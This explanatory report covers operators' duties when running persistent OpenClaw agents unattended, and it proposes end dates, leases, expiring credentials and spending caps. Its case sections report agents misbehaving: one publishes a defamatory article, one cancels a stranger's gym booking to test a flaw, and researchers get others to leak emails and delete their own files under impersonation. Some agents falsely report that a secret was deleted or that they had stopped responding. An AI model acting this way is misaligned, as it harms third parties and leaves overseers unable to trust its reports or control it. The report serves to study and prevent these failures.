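# Running autonomous AI agents unattended on self-hosted or rented servers: the duties of the operator

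## What a persistent agent is and who controls each part of it

An AI agent is software in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, using tools such as a web browser, a command line or an email account. A persistent agent keeps its memory across sessions and goes on acting without a new request from a person each time, whereas a chatbot answers a question and then waits for the next one. Someone can give a persistent agent a goal on Monday and find on Friday that it has been sending emails, publishing posts and changing files all week.

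Until recently this took a fair amount of engineering. In November 2025 the Austrian programmer Peter Steinberger published the first version of what is now OpenClaw, a free program that anyone can install on a home computer or a rented server and instruct through a messaging app such as Telegram. OpenClaw is an agent framework, the program that connects a language model to memory, tools and a schedule. By 2 March 2026 the project had about 247,000 bookmarks and 47,700 copies of its code on the code-sharing site GitHub, and Chinese companies including Tencent had announced services based on it. Those figures measure interest in the project and don't show how many agents are running.

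An agent's operator is whoever starts it, gives it its goal and accounts, and can change or stop it. The operator may be an organisation, but with OpenClaw it is often one private person. The operator may rely on two companies, a host that rents out the server the agent runs on and a model supplier that answers the agent's calls to a language model over the internet. What an operator can fairly be expected to do for other people depends largely on which parts of the agent the operator controls, and which parts somebody else could shut down if the operator did not.

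The word "operator" has other uses. In the EU AI Act, it covers providers, deployers, importers, distributors and some others. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, uses it for a business or developer that builds a product on Claude, and OpenAI once named a product Operator.

### One cycle, from timer to memory

Suppose an operator asks an agent to look for bugs in open-source software and offer fixes, and then goes to bed. The language model produces text only when a program sends it text, so a timer called the heartbeat triggers it while the operator sleeps. In OpenClaw, the timer is part of the Gateway, the framework's central program, which runs continuously in the background. Scheduled work runs "inside the Gateway process, not inside the model", according to OpenClaw's *How automations work*.

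According to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat*, the heartbeat wakes the agent every 30 minutes by default, or every hour for operators who log in to Anthropic's models in certain ways. It runs day and night unless the operator restricts it to certain hours, so at the 30-minute interval the agent wakes sixteen times while the operator sleeps for eight hours. The newest version has no separate heartbeat feature. New installations instead get an ordinary scheduled job called "Proactive check", which the operator can edit or delete, according to OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration*. The usual interval is still 30 minutes, and for most purposes only the name has changed.

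When the timer fires, the Gateway assembles the text that the model will read: the framework's standing instructions, the operator's own configuration files, the conversation so far and the agent's memory. The memory consists mainly of plain text files in a folder. One file holds long-term facts and decisions, and the framework loads it at the start of a session. Dated files hold each day's notes, which the agent can search. "The model only remembers what gets saved to disk", according to OpenClaw's *Memory overview*, so an operator can read the files to see what the agent will remember.

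The heartbeat adds a short message of its own. By default, this message instructs the model to follow a checklist if there is one, use the scheduling tool for anything that recurs, leave old tasks from past chats alone, and answer with a fixed code word if nothing needs attention. A fresh installation therefore does fairly little. Overnight work comes from the operator's checklist and any jobs already scheduled.

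The Gateway sends all this to the model, which returns either a reply or a request to use a tool, such as a command that downloads a project's code. The model cannot run the command itself. The framework checks that the request has the form the tool expects, runs the command and sends the output back to the model, which uses it to choose its next action. The agent can go through many such rounds each time it wakes. The form check does not test whether an action is wise, so the operator has to set up approval rules or restrict the tools to guard against unwise actions. OpenClaw's *Agent loop* lists the full sequence as intake, context assembly, model inference, tool execution, streaming (passing the output on as it appears) and persistence.

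In the last step, persistence, the framework saves the transcript, and the agent may add notes to its memory files. These records make the next cycle different from this one. If the model has answered with the code word, the operator gets no message, even though the agent may have run a dozen commands before concluding that it had nothing to report. Earlier versions of OpenClaw also skipped a heartbeat when the framework had no private address at which to message the operator. According to the OpenClaw migration notes, the developers removed this rule, so a converted heartbeat now runs even if the framework has no way to send anyone the results.

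The Gateway then waits for the next tick, but other events can wake the agent early, for example when a command it started in the background finishes. If the operator sets the heartbeat interval to zero, the regular ticks stop, but these other events can still wake the agent.

Other frameworks use much the same mechanism as OpenClaw. Nous Research's *Session Heartbeats (/heartbeat)* explains that Hermes, the AI company's own framework, has the same kind of timer, which fires only while the program that owns it is running. But a scheduled run in Hermes cannot create further scheduled jobs, because Nous Research disabled the scheduling tool inside such runs "to prevent runaway scheduling loops". OpenClaw's default heartbeat message points the model towards the scheduling tool, and unless the operator's permissions forbid it, an OpenClaw agent can schedule more jobs for itself while unattended.

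### Who can switch off which part

The operator can control every part of this system. But stopping one part often leaves the others running, and an operator in a hurry can easily stop the wrong one.

Pressing Stop cancels the run in progress, but the scheduler still starts recurring jobs at their next scheduled time, so the agent may be running again within half an hour. Restarting the Gateway does not clear these jobs, because OpenClaw keeps its schedules in a database on disk. On a rented server, the standard installation also registers the Gateway as a service that the operating system restarts five seconds after it exits, a setting that OpenClaw's *Linux server* recommends for reliability. If an operator kills the process without stopping the service, the Gateway will therefore start again.

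Both the operator and the agent can write to the memory files. Deleting them will change what the agent does next, but it won't stop anything that is running. Memory is also the wrong place for rules that have to hold. The model will probably follow a line such as "ask me before you write to strangers", but the OpenClaw developers warn that memory "does not enforce policy". In its advice on OpenClaw, the *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's technology regulator, the Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), recommends using system-level controls to enforce human approval where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule that exists only in its prompt.

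Credentials are the passwords and keys that let the agent into an email account or a code-sharing site. Either the operator or the service that issued a credential can revoke it (cancel it) at the service, even if the agent is still running and the operator has lost access to the machine. Each revocation ends the agent's access to only one account, however, and an operator who never listed the accounts may not remember them all.

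An agent does nothing without a model, even when its timer fires, so the model supplier can in effect switch it off by refusing its calls. In March 2026 Anthropic limited the use of its Claude subscriptions in open agent platforms. Hugging Face, which distributes openly available models, responded with a short guide, *Liberate your OpenClaw* (2026), which gives two ways to restart a cut-off agent, using either another hosted model or one on the operator's own hardware. Both are quick, and the memory, credentials and schedule can stay where they are. OpenClaw's *Local models* advises operators to keep several models configured, with a downloaded one as a possible fallback for a hosted one, so a refusal may not interrupt the agent at all. A supplier's refusal is therefore much less effective against an operator who has made such arrangements.

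The last part is the machine. Only the operator or a power cut can turn off a home computer, but the hosting company can also turn off a rented server. An operator who has backed up the agent's files, as operators are supposed to do regularly, can then set up the same agent on another company's server.

### Three common set-ups

Who else can intervene depends mostly on two choices the operator makes at the start: where the framework runs and where the model runs.

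| | Rented server, model supplier | Home machine, model supplier | Home machine, downloaded model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where the framework and memory are | On the host's hardware | At the operator's home | At the operator's home |
| Where the model runs | At the supplier | At the supplier | At the operator's home |
| Who besides the operator can halt the agent | Host; supplier, if there is no fallback model | Supplier, if there is no fallback model | No host or supplier |
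| Who can revoke single accounts | The services that issued them | The same | The same |
| What tends to interrupt it by accident | Very little | Sleep mode, power cuts, lost connection | The same, plus too little memory for the model |

An agent on a rented server is the most likely to keep running after its operator stops paying attention to it. The Gateway and all its files are on the server, and the operator only uses a laptop or phone to access them, so closing the laptop doesn't stop the agent. A home machine runs no scheduled tasks while it is asleep. This is a crude safeguard, and operators who want their agent to work at night will disable sleep.

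An operator who runs a downloaded model on their own hardware has neither a host nor a model supplier. Sources disagree about what hardware this requires, and so about how many people can afford it. The OpenClaw developers advise at least two fully equipped Mac Studio computers or an equivalent rig, at about $30,000 or more, for comfortable use, and consider a single graphics card with 24 GB of memory good only for lighter work. Hugging Face recommends a model that it says works very well with 32 GB of memory. NVIDIA's *Install a local-first AI agent* includes models for graphics cards with 12 to 16 GB, which many people own for playing games. NVIDIA sells the cards and Hugging Face distributes the models, so both have reasons to be optimistic, but small models are improving quickly and the lower figures are probably enough for a simple agent.

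Small or heavily compressed models may not be enough for a careful operator. OpenClaw's developers warn that such models are more open to prompt injection, in which someone plants text in a web page or an email and the model mistakes it for an instruction. Local models also run without the filters that a supplier may apply to requests and answers. The cheapest version of the third set-up therefore uses a model that is easier to mislead and that no company can cut off.

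### Action-space, autonomy and the unattended run

Two agents on the same framework can differ greatly in the harm they could do overnight. IMDA distinguishes two reasons for this. An agent's action-space is the range of actions it can take, which depends on its tools and their permissions. Its autonomy is how freely it can decide how to act towards a goal, which depends on its instructions and on how far people are involved. For example, one software agent might be able to search and read any file it chooses to diagnose a fault, but have no power to change anything. It has more autonomy but a smaller action-space than an agent that can browse the web and modify files but needs a person's approval at every step.

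For someone running an agent alone, it is safer to rely on limits to the agent's action-space (the actions it can take) than on limits to its autonomy. Limits on action-space still work while the operator is asleep, whereas most limits on autonomy need a person to respond. For example, an agent without the password to an email account cannot send email from it, whatever its model outputs.

Feng and colleagues put autonomy on a scale of five levels in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*. They treat it as a design decision, separate from how capable the agent is, and name each level after the role left to the user:

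- Level 1, operator (yet another sense of the word): the user plans and directs the work and calls on the agent for help.
- Level 2, collaborator: the user and the agent divide the work, and the user can take over at any time.
- Level 3, consultant: the agent leads and asks for the user's preferences and feedback.
- Level 4, approver: the agent turns to the user only when it is stuck, needs a password or wants a signature on a consequential action.
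- Level 5, observer: the user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch, and has no other control.

An agent that works through the night without asking anyone is closest to Level 5, but the fit is imperfect because the five levels describe how an agent is designed, while "unattended" describes what its operator is doing. A run is unattended when no person would notice a harmful action and respond within a stated time. A Level 5 user is still an observer, but an installation can lose its observer without any change to its settings, for example when the operator stops following the log to board a plane. A Level 4 agent can also be unattended, for every action that does not need approval.

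The definition needs the stated time because how often an operator needs to check depends on what the agent can do. Checking the log once an hour is enough to count as attending to an agent that sorts holiday photographs, but it is almost useless for an agent that can publish under its own name, because a post can do its damage within an hour.

*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* suggests that the risks of Level 5 may outweigh its benefits in most cases. The exceptions it suggests are tasks in which human intervention demonstrably makes the result worse, and closed environments from which the agent's actions cannot reach the outside world. A persistent agent with a browser and an email account does not run in a closed environment. IMDA advises users of OpenClaw to log all of the agent's actions and to "avoid leaving the agent unsupervised for extended periods", but does not specify how long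 "extended" is. IMDA wrote this advice for organisations, which can have staff supervise an agent in shifts, whereas a private operator cannot supervise one while asleep.

### Goals that never finish

Many tasks have a clear end, such as converting a set of files, and OpenClaw deletes one-off jobs from its schedule once they succeed. A goal such as "Improve open-source software" is never finished because there is always another project with another bug, so someone or something outside the agent has to stop the work. MJ Rathbun, the OpenClaw agent that published an attack on a volunteer programmer in February 2026, had an open-ended goal of this kind.

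A persistent agent differs from an episodic one in what it carries forward as well as how long it runs. *Always-On Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers usually build and test agents as episodic systems, which receive a task, act, return a result and reset. Developers can argue that such an agent is safe one episode at a time, on the grounds that it behaves well if the prompt is clean and it has permission for each tool call. That argument fails once the agent carries anything from one episode to the next. A stored password can give access long after the operator meant that access to end. A summary from months ago can outweigh fresh evidence because the memory search ranks it higher. An attacker's text, saved during an ordinary conversation, can take effect much later, in a session where the prompt contains nothing suspicious.

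Ding and colleagues call an agent "always-on" if it retains this state, even if it doesn't run continuously, so their definition would include an assistant that remembers its user but acts only on request. A heartbeat makes the problem worse, because an old record can then lead to a new action without a person involved. Their survey of 435 works found that researchers have focused more on how agents accumulate and retrieve state than on how anyone governs, repairs or deletes it.

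It is easier to establish how long the software lets agents run than how long operators actually leave them running. By default, OpenClaw limits a detached job to 60 minutes and a single attempt by a model to 48 hours. These settings cap individual runs, not the life of the agent, and they are evidence of what the developers thought somebody might need rather than of what people do. A recurring job that works properly stays on the schedule until the operator or the agent itself removes or disables it. At the default interval, an agent on a rented server wakes 672 times in two weeks, even if its operator is on holiday.

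## What happened when agents were left running

MJ Rathbun was an agent whose task was to find bugs in science-related open-source projects and submit fixes. It is the best-documented case of a privately run agent under light supervision, mainly because Scott Shambaugh, the programmer it attacked, went through its public activity and later published its operator's explanation. Outsiders still can't confirm whether a person told the agent to attack.

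### How the operator set up MJ Rathbun

The operator, who has stayed anonymous, ran OpenClaw on an isolated virtual machine (a simulated computer without access to the operator's files) and gave the agent its own accounts. This kept the operator's personal data from leaking but didn't protect other people, because the agent could still post anything it wrote to the open internet.

The operator also switched between models from several suppliers. Shambaugh writes in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that, as a result, no one company could see everything the agent was doing. A supplier that handles only some of the calls is less likely to notice a reason to cut the agent off.

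The operator had the agent create and manage scheduled jobs for almost everything, from finding new projects to answering comments. The operator also told it to blog often about its work, so that the operator could read the blog "rather then getting messages". The blog was therefore the operator's main way of checking on the agent, and anything on it was already public by the time the operator read it. When the agent reported a comment on its code, the operator usually replied with something like "you respond, dont ask me".

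OpenClaw agents have a file called SOUL.md, which describes the character the model should adopt. The file for the agent MJ Rathbun described it as a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and not to "let humans or AI bully or intimidate you". A section headed "The Only Real Rule" told the agent not to be an asshole or leak private information, and said everything else was "fair game".

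Shambaugh was most struck by how unremarkable this file is. It contains no jailbreak (text designed to get around a model's safety training) and no instruction to harm anyone. Like OpenClaw's default version, it includes an invitation for the agent to rewrite the file as it learns, and the operator could not say when the lines about not standing down and championing free speech had appeared or changed. So the operator may not have written the instructions that mattered most, and was not keeping track of them. The file still contained its one rule against bad behaviour, which did not prevent what followed.

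### The article and the 59 hours around it

In February 2026 the agent submitted a small speed improvement to matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts. It was responding to a task the maintainers had labelled as suitable for newcomers. Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the submission because matplotlib restricts contributions from AI agents.

The agent then published an article of about 1,100 words accusing Shambaugh of gatekeeping. It linked to the article in a comment under the closed submission, writing "Judge the code, not the coder", as quoted by Willison (2026), a programmer who blogs about language models. The article drew on research into Shambaugh personally and included plain factual errors. The agent later posted an apology but left the article online.

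Shambaugh spent hours that day writing a public reply. Few targets would have been as well placed to do so, because Shambaugh had been following OpenClaw, recognised the author as an agent, and had removed personal details from data brokers' lists well before the dispute. The reply was still only a partial success, as roughly a quarter of the people who commented on the dispute sided with the agent, according to The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer*.

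Shambaugh also reconstructed the agent's working hours from its GitHub activity, using a method that Robert Lehmann sent in after a public appeal. The agent had worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours.

| When (February 2026) | What happened |
|---|---|
| Tuesday 10, evening | The continuous run begins |
| Wednesday 11, about 8 hours into the run | The agent publishes the article |
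| Friday 13, morning | The 59-hour run ends; the code submission, the article and the apology all fall within it |
| The following days | The agent goes on submitting code to other projects and blogging |
| About the 17th, six days after the article | The operator comes forward anonymously |
| By the 21st | The GitHub account is inactive and the operator has deleted the machine |

A 24-hour limit on the run would have taken effect sixteen hours too late to prevent the article. But it would have ended the run before the second night, so the agent could not have continued for days while Shambaugh publicly asked everyone with an OpenClaw agent to check whether this one was theirs. Preventing the article would have required a check before publication, but the operator had told the agent not to ask.

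### What the operator said and did

The operator described the project as "a kind of social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and described their own part in it as "five to ten word replies with min supervision". They denied having told the agent to attack Shambaugh and said they had not read the article before it went up. (One line of the denial actually reads "I did tell it what to say or how to respond". Given the sentences on either side, a "not" has almost certainly dropped out.)

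By this account, the operator learned from the agent that it had received negative feedback after linking to the article, and replied only, "you should act more professional". The agent later wrote on GitHub that it had also received guidance not to waste tokens arguing with maintainers, but its comment gives a muddled account of who deployed it, and Shambaugh puts little weight on the comment.

The operator apologized conditionally, writing "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize," and did not explain why the agent had kept running for six days after the article. Shambaugh guesses that the operator was too interested in how the experiment would turn out to end it. I think the simpler explanation is that nothing in the set-up required the operator to make a decision, so leaving the agent on took no effort.

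Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down and asked GitHub to keep the account as a public record. A notice that the agent would "cease all activity indefinitely" then appeared on its profile, and the operator deleted the virtual machine and the rented server, according to Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026). The deletions stopped the agent, but presumably also destroyed the logs and the edit history of SOUL.md, which Shambaugh had asked to see and which could have shown how the article came about.

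### How far a person directed it

Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent wrote and published the article without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved it, and a 5% chance that there was no autonomous agent, only a person writing the posts or prompting a chatbot by hand. The last possibility is plausible, since a study from Tsinghua University estimated that people posing as bots produced 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents.

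The evidence for the first explanation includes the agent's regular activity through the night, the speed at which it wrote long posts, and their style, which is unlike the operator's own misspelt and wandering prose. This is good evidence that a model wrote the article and that a scheduler was running, but much weaker evidence that nobody asked for the article. An operator who sent a single line telling the agent to hit back would have left the same traces, and Willison notes that prompting a bot to do this kind of thing is trivially easy.

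The remaining evidence is mostly about motive. The agent apologised and made no further attacks, which would be odd for someone trolling, and there was little reason to expect the article to go viral. But the operator is anonymous, may have invented parts of the story, and had good reason to play down their involvement. The operator's version of SOUL.md matches one the agent published, apart from a few missing lines at the end, but the operator could also post to the agent's blog. Shambaugh's estimate of 75% seems reasonable to me, though perhaps a little high.

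A similar episode on Wikipedia makes the first explanation somewhat easier to believe. After editors blocked an agent called Tom from contributing, it published several posts complaining about them, according to 404 Media's *An AI Agent Was Banned From Creating Wikipedia Articles*. In this case reporters could find the operator, a technology executive whose purpose was as harmless as fixing bugs in scientific software. According to Gizmodo, the executive thought that Wikipedia lacked important material and that the agent could probably do a decent job of adding it.

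Whether the operator ordered the article is uncertain, but this matters less to what an operator owes others than the argument over it suggests. If the operator ordered it, they are clearly to blame. If they did not, they still learned of it while the agent was running and left the agent on. However the law treats each case, the operator left the agent running for six days in both.

### Six agents and twenty researchers

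A single case with an anonymous operator and deleted logs is limited evidence. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment for which logs were available. The team ran six OpenClaw agents around the clock, each on its own virtual machine, with memory files, an email account, access to a Discord server and unrestricted command-line access. Four agents used Kimi K2.5, a Chinese open-weight model, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Over two weeks, twenty AI researchers talked to the agents and tried to make them fail.

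The result is eleven case studies, nearly all of them failures, plus five attacks that did not work as planned. The study gives no failure rates and does not try to. Its logic is that of a break-in test, in which one success is enough to show that the door opens. Many of the successes needed no technical skill:

- A researcher with no authority over an agent claimed to be in a hurry and got a list of 124 emails, most of them unrelated to that researcher.
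- One agent refused to give out a Social Security number contained in an email, then handed over the whole email with the number in it.
- Someone who changed their display name to the owner's and opened a new private chat persuaded an agent to delete its own memory and configuration files.
- An agent posted an account of its first week online that named six researchers without their consent.

Other failures affect how an operator can supervise an agent. One researcher asked an agent called Ash to keep a secret and then to delete the email that contained it. Ash had no tool for deleting email, so after some back and forth it wiped its own email set-up and reported that the secret was gone. The owner found the message still in the mailbox at the email provider. In another exchange, under pressure from a researcher, Ash announced more than a dozen times that it was done responding, but kept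 responding whenever somebody new wrote to it. An operator who checks on an agent mainly by reading its own account of its work, as MJ Rathbun's did, would have been misled in both cases.

### Tasks with no end condition

Shapira and colleagues also made four attempts to get agents stuck in endless activity.

In the first case, a researcher asked Ash to watch its files until nothing had changed. Ash checked for about three minutes, found that the files were stable and stopped. The request included an end condition, which Ash applied sensibly.

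In the second case, the researcher asked Ash to write the time of its last check into a file and then monitor that same file, so that each check would change the file being checked. Ash started two background programs with no stopping condition and reported "Setup Complete!" When asked what would happen with ten such files, it correctly answered that they would waste resources and that the programs would be hard to kill later, but it left the two existing programs running and offered to build a bigger version.

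In the third attempt, an agent called Flux mistook its own messages on the shared server for those of a second copy of itself, and began publishing its source code to compare. Flux ended the conversation itself after about six minutes.

For the fourth, the researcher told Ash and Flux to answer each other's messages, each time with a thought and a follow-up question. They kept going for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens (the word fragments that models read and write). Unprompted, they began designing a protocol for coordinating agents, and Flux set up a scheduled job to check for new messages from Ash indefinitely. Both figures are minimums because the case summary gives them as totals "so far", although elsewhere the paper describes an exchange that lasted over a week before the owner intervened.

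Sixty thousand tokens is roughly the length of a short novel, and over nine days it probably cost very little. The low cost is part of the problem, because a large bill would have attracted attention. The exchange was also polite and had no built-in reason to stop.

The experiment grew out of a false alarm. Two agents seemed to be stuck in a loop, and their owner panicked and took Flux down, only to learn that a person had been prompting them every few messages. Even owners who are watching a conversation between agents can mistake a prompted exchange for a loop or miss a real one.

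The study provides limited evidence about unattended agents because a person prompted most of the agents' actions and the scheduling features were so unreliable that timed jobs often failed to run. Even after a software update fixed some of the faults, the agents rarely used those features to pursue goals on their own. They tended to ask for detailed instructions instead, and Ash did so even after its owner had told it to act autonomously. MJ Rathbun's operator had countered this tendency by telling the agent to schedule nearly everything itself and to stop asking. Asking too often is irritating, but it is also a safeguard that takes the operator no effort to keep.

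### A gym class and a hobbyist network

Problems can also arise while the operator is present. In August 2026 ABC News in Australia reported on a man it called Andrew, who had asked an OpenClaw agent to book his gym classes. Within minutes the agent told him it could book classes much further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew, who was fourth on the waiting list for another class, asked whether the agent could move him to the top.

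The agent found that the booking system did not check whether a user was entitled to cancel someone else's reservation. It tested this by cancelling the reservation of the person in first place, and reported that "it actually went through" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *AI Genie in the Wild*). Andrew was now third, and a stranger had lost their place. When he asked the agent to reverse the cancellation, it replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back", according to Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society. He then had the agent write to the software supplier about the flaw.

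By most definitions this agent was attended. Its operator was reading its messages and objected almost at once, but the cancellation had already gone through and he could not undo it. Andrew had asked only whether something was possible, and the agent tested it on another customer. Requiring approval before the agent changed anything belonging to someone else might have prevented this, but a shorter review interval would not have. ASD (2026), a statement from the Australian Signals Directorate, Australia's cyber-security agency, recommends that a person review and approve actions, particularly where an agent may interact with third-party services or other users.

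The story depends largely on Andrew's own account, which many readers doubted because he works for a company that sells AI products. The published versions also differ on whether the agent could book weeks or months ahead. Axios called it Australia's first known autonomous AI hack, but ASD's statement cites the ABC report without independently confirming it. OpenClaw's creator, Peter Steinberger, told Information Age that the latest models from leading laboratories will usually refuse to behave this way. That may well be true, but operators can choose older or weaker models.

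In the other case, the operator was among those harmed. According to InfoQ (2026), in May 2026 somebody gave an agent full access to an Amazon cloud account and a deadline to scan DN42, a network that hobbyists run for practice, often on small rented servers. Such a scan probes every machine for open services. Lan Tian's *AI Agent Bankrupted Their Operator While Trying to Scan DN42* recounts how the hobbyists asked for a way to opt out and tried to trap the agent in useless text, while the agent built a website with notes on how people behaved in their chat channel.

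The operator shut the agent down after about 24 hours, giving the reason as "the cost too high and much charges on card". The bill was $6,531.30. The operator's message did not mention the volunteers, who had been dealing with the agent for a day. Kelly, writing for a company that sells controls for AI agents, cautions that the whole account comes from Lan Tian and the operator's messages, and that outsiders cannot check the originals.

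### Which safeguard was missing

In the table below, an end date is a preset time when the agent stops by itself. A review counts only if a person looked in time to prevent or limit the harm. A stop is a person's ability to halt the agent, and a contact is a way for someone affected to reach the operator. The table omits cases that harmed only the operator, such as the agent that deleted its user's inbox, which appear in the discussion of how to stop an agent.

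| Case | End date | Review | Stop | Contact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MJ Rathbun | Missing | Missing before publication | Available, but unused for at least six days | Missing; Shambaugh had to appeal in public |
| Nine-day exchange in *Agents of Chaos* | Missing | Late; the owner stepped in after more than a week | Available | Present; owners and researchers shared a chat server |
| Gym booking | Irrelevant; the harm took minutes | Missing before the cancellation | Available, but could not restore the lost place | None known for the displaced customer |
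| DN42 scan | A deadline for the task, but no known automatic stop | Too slow; about a day | Worked, after about 24 hours | Volunteers could reach the agent; no known route to the operator |

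## Setting an end: experiment windows, leases and spending caps

MJ Rathbun kept running by default, and turning it off took effort. With a limit fixed in advance, an agent stops unless somebody acts to keep it going, so an operator who falls ill or loses interest does not leave it running. Such a limit matters most for open-ended goals, which have no endpoint.

### Why Zittrain wanted agents to run out of steps

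In *Jonathan Zittrain on Controlling AI Agents* (Zittrain, Frazier and Patja, 2024), a podcast interview about an article in The Atlantic, Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain argued that agents may keep running after the people who launched them have stopped watching. A subscription service requires regular payments, each of which is a natural checkpoint and leaves a trail back to the customer if something goes wrong. An agent keeps running without further action from anyone, and "whoever got it started might be long gone".

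Unpaid bills won't soon stop a forgotten agent if its operator has paid in advance. Zittrain imagines someone buying ten years of computing time, or putting $500 into an agent that makes another person's life miserable wherever their name appears online. The customer might forget the grudge long before the money ran out. *Agent Inheritance Protocol* (2026), a piece of design fiction written as a technical standard from 2035, describes a more extreme case. Its agents run on a blockchain, a ledger shared by so many computers that nobody can switch it off, and they keep trading and hiring after their owners die. A milder version of the problem can arise when someone loses interest in a hobby project and leaves its agent running on a prepaid server.

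Zittrain's proposed remedy is modelled on how the internet handles lost data. Every packet carries a counter called its time to live. Each router that forwards the packet subtracts one, and the router that brings the counter to zero discards the packet, so it cannot circle in a loop forever. Zittrain proposes that an agent should likewise stop after a certain number of steps, until a person revives it. Some kinds of agent might get more steps than others. Outsiders could see the number, and might be wary of an agent with a million steps left.

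The sender of a packet cannot stop routers from counting, because other people own them. An agent, however, takes most of its steps on a machine its operator controls, so the operator can raise the limit or remove the counter. A model supplier could count calls, but only the ones it handles. Leaving aside whether any law limits run time, a private operator's limit is therefore mostly self-imposed, and the practical problem is to make it hard to break by accident.

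Participants at a March 2026 workshop that Zittrain helped to organise were still asking how tethered agents should be to their creators, according to the Berkman Klein Center's *Building the Infrastructure of the Agentic Age* (2026). Several engineering proposals have adopted the idea of a time to live, usually measured in hours instead of steps.

### A fixed end date

The simplest limit is an experiment window, with a start and an end that the operator fixes in advance. The end should be a date and time rather than a duration. If the server reboots on the fifth day of a seven-day countdown, a carelessly written program will start again from seven.

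Something then has to stop the agent at the set time. A line in its instructions such as "stop on Friday" is the weakest option, because the agent keeps running if the model ignores it. A scheduled job inside the framework is a little better, but the agent may be able to edit the schedule. An operating system timer under an account that the agent cannot use is better still. The timer has to disable the service as well as end the process, because otherwise a rented server will restart OpenClaw's Gateway. *The Law of Stop* (2026) gives the general rule that a stop must rest on controls that the agent "cannot alter, disable, or circumvent".

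Many installations let an agent disable the timer meant to stop it. Shapira and colleagues, for example, gave some of their agents administrator rights, which are enough to delete any timer on the same machine. An operator who does this has to put the timer elsewhere, such as on a second computer that can turn the server off through the hosting company's control panel. The operator can also rent the server only until the end date, with automatic renewal off. The hosting company then enforces the limit, but the operator must copy any files worth keeping before the rental ends.

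A fixed end date gives no protection before it arrives. If the operator disappears on the first day of a 30-day experiment, the agent may run without an operator for the other 29 days.

### A lease that a person renews

A lease is permission to run that lapses after a set time unless a person renews it. In a simple version, a file holds the expiry time, and a small program checks it every minute and stops the agent once the time has passed. The agent can access neither the file nor the program. To renew the lease, the operator signs in with a password the agent does not have and enters a later time.

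Suppose an operator renews a T-hour lease each time just as it expires. If the operator disappears, the agent keeps running until the current lease expires. This takes at most T hours, when the operator disappears just after a renewal, and T/2 hours on average if the disappearance is equally likely at any moment. For a 24-hour lease, the maximum is 24 hours and the average is 12. At OpenClaw's default interval, 24 hours still allows 48 heartbeats.

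Operators will want some slack, so that one late evening does not stop the agent. They might take a 48-hour lease and renew it every 24 hours. If the operator then disappears, the agent keeps running for between 24 and 48 hours, or 36 on average if the timing is random. In general, a lease of length T renewed every R hours leaves between T − R and T hours, with an average of T − R/2. This average is optimistic, because people do not disappear at random. An operator who renews the lease just before boarding a plane leaves the agent running for nearly the full 48 hours, twice the worst case for a 24-hour lease renewed daily.

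Anthropic has built something close to a lease into Claude Code, its programming agent. A recurring task that belongs to a single session expires seven days after it is created. It runs one last time and then deletes itself, which "bounds how long a forgotten loop can run". Anyone who wants to keep the task longer has to cancel and recreate it, and resuming an old session does not bring an expired task back. But the model can also create scheduled tasks, so the expiry alone does not guarantee that a person renews them. Anthropic also offers more durable schedules in the cloud and in its desktop program.

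The agent's own chat is a bad place to accept renewals. In the experiment by Shapira and colleagues, an agent refused an impostor in a shared channel, where it recognised them by the user number behind their display name, but later obeyed the same person in a private chat. Anyone who could pass for the operator in this way could extend the run.

### Credentials that expire

If the checking program crashes, the lease described above will not stop the agent. A credential that expires automatically avoids this problem because the service that issued it enforces the limit, without relying on the operator's machine.

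Many credentials do not expire. A static API key, the long password a program uses to identify itself to a model supplier or another service, works for whoever holds it until somebody cancels it. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026), a review of how agents get permission to use tools, describes the revocation of such keys as "manual, irregular" and notes that a key cannot be limited to a particular purpose or period.

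A common alternative is a token that the account holder grants through a consent screen. This token may last only an hour, but the program often receives a second one that lets it fetch new tokens without asking anybody. It can then keep its access until the second token expires, which may take months or never happen. An operator who checks only the first token's lifetime will expect the agent to lose access much sooner than it does.

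Like revocation, expiry cuts off only one service at a time, and a service will still publish a post it has already scheduled. An agent with permission to create keys can replace an expired one. The Five Eyes cyber-security agencies address expiry in their guidance for organisations, but a private operator has to work through the accounts by hand. The sensible order is to start with the model key and the keys for any fallback models, then move on to whatever lets the agent publish, send messages or spend money.

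Saved approvals can also outlast their purpose. An operator who clicks "always allow" is usually thinking of the request on the screen. *When Consent Outlives Context* (2026) examined how eight deployed agents handle permissions and showed on three systems that old approvals could still authorise actions after circumstances had changed. Matching new requests more closely to the original approval reduced the problem but did not remove it.

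*Lingering Authority* (2026) proposes ending temporary permissions when the part of the work that needed them is finished. In its example, a coding agent has to carry a timeout setting from one file into another. The agent starts with access to the first file and its test, and the system opens the second file on request but refuses access to unrelated packaging notes. Ending permissions this way fits the work better than a timer if the work has clear parts. An agent with an open-ended goal can always begin another part, so its operator still needs to set an end date.

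### Caps on spending and actions

A spending cap ends the run when the budget is spent. If the budget is B and the agent spends c an hour, the money lasts B/c hours. With B = $20 and c = $0.50, that is 40 hours. If the lease lasts T = 24 hours and the operator disappears right after starting the agent, the lease ends the run at hour 24, with $12 spent. If the operator renews the lease at hour 24, the cap ends the run at hour 40, before the second lease expires.

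The two limits are equal when the agent spends B/T, here about $0.83 an hour:

| Spending per hour | How long $20 lasts | What ends the run if nobody renews a 24-hour lease |
|---|---|---|
| $0.05 | 400 hours | The lease |
| $0.50 | 40 hours | The lease |
| $0.83 | About 24 hours | Both, at about the same time |
| $5.00 | 4 hours | The budget |

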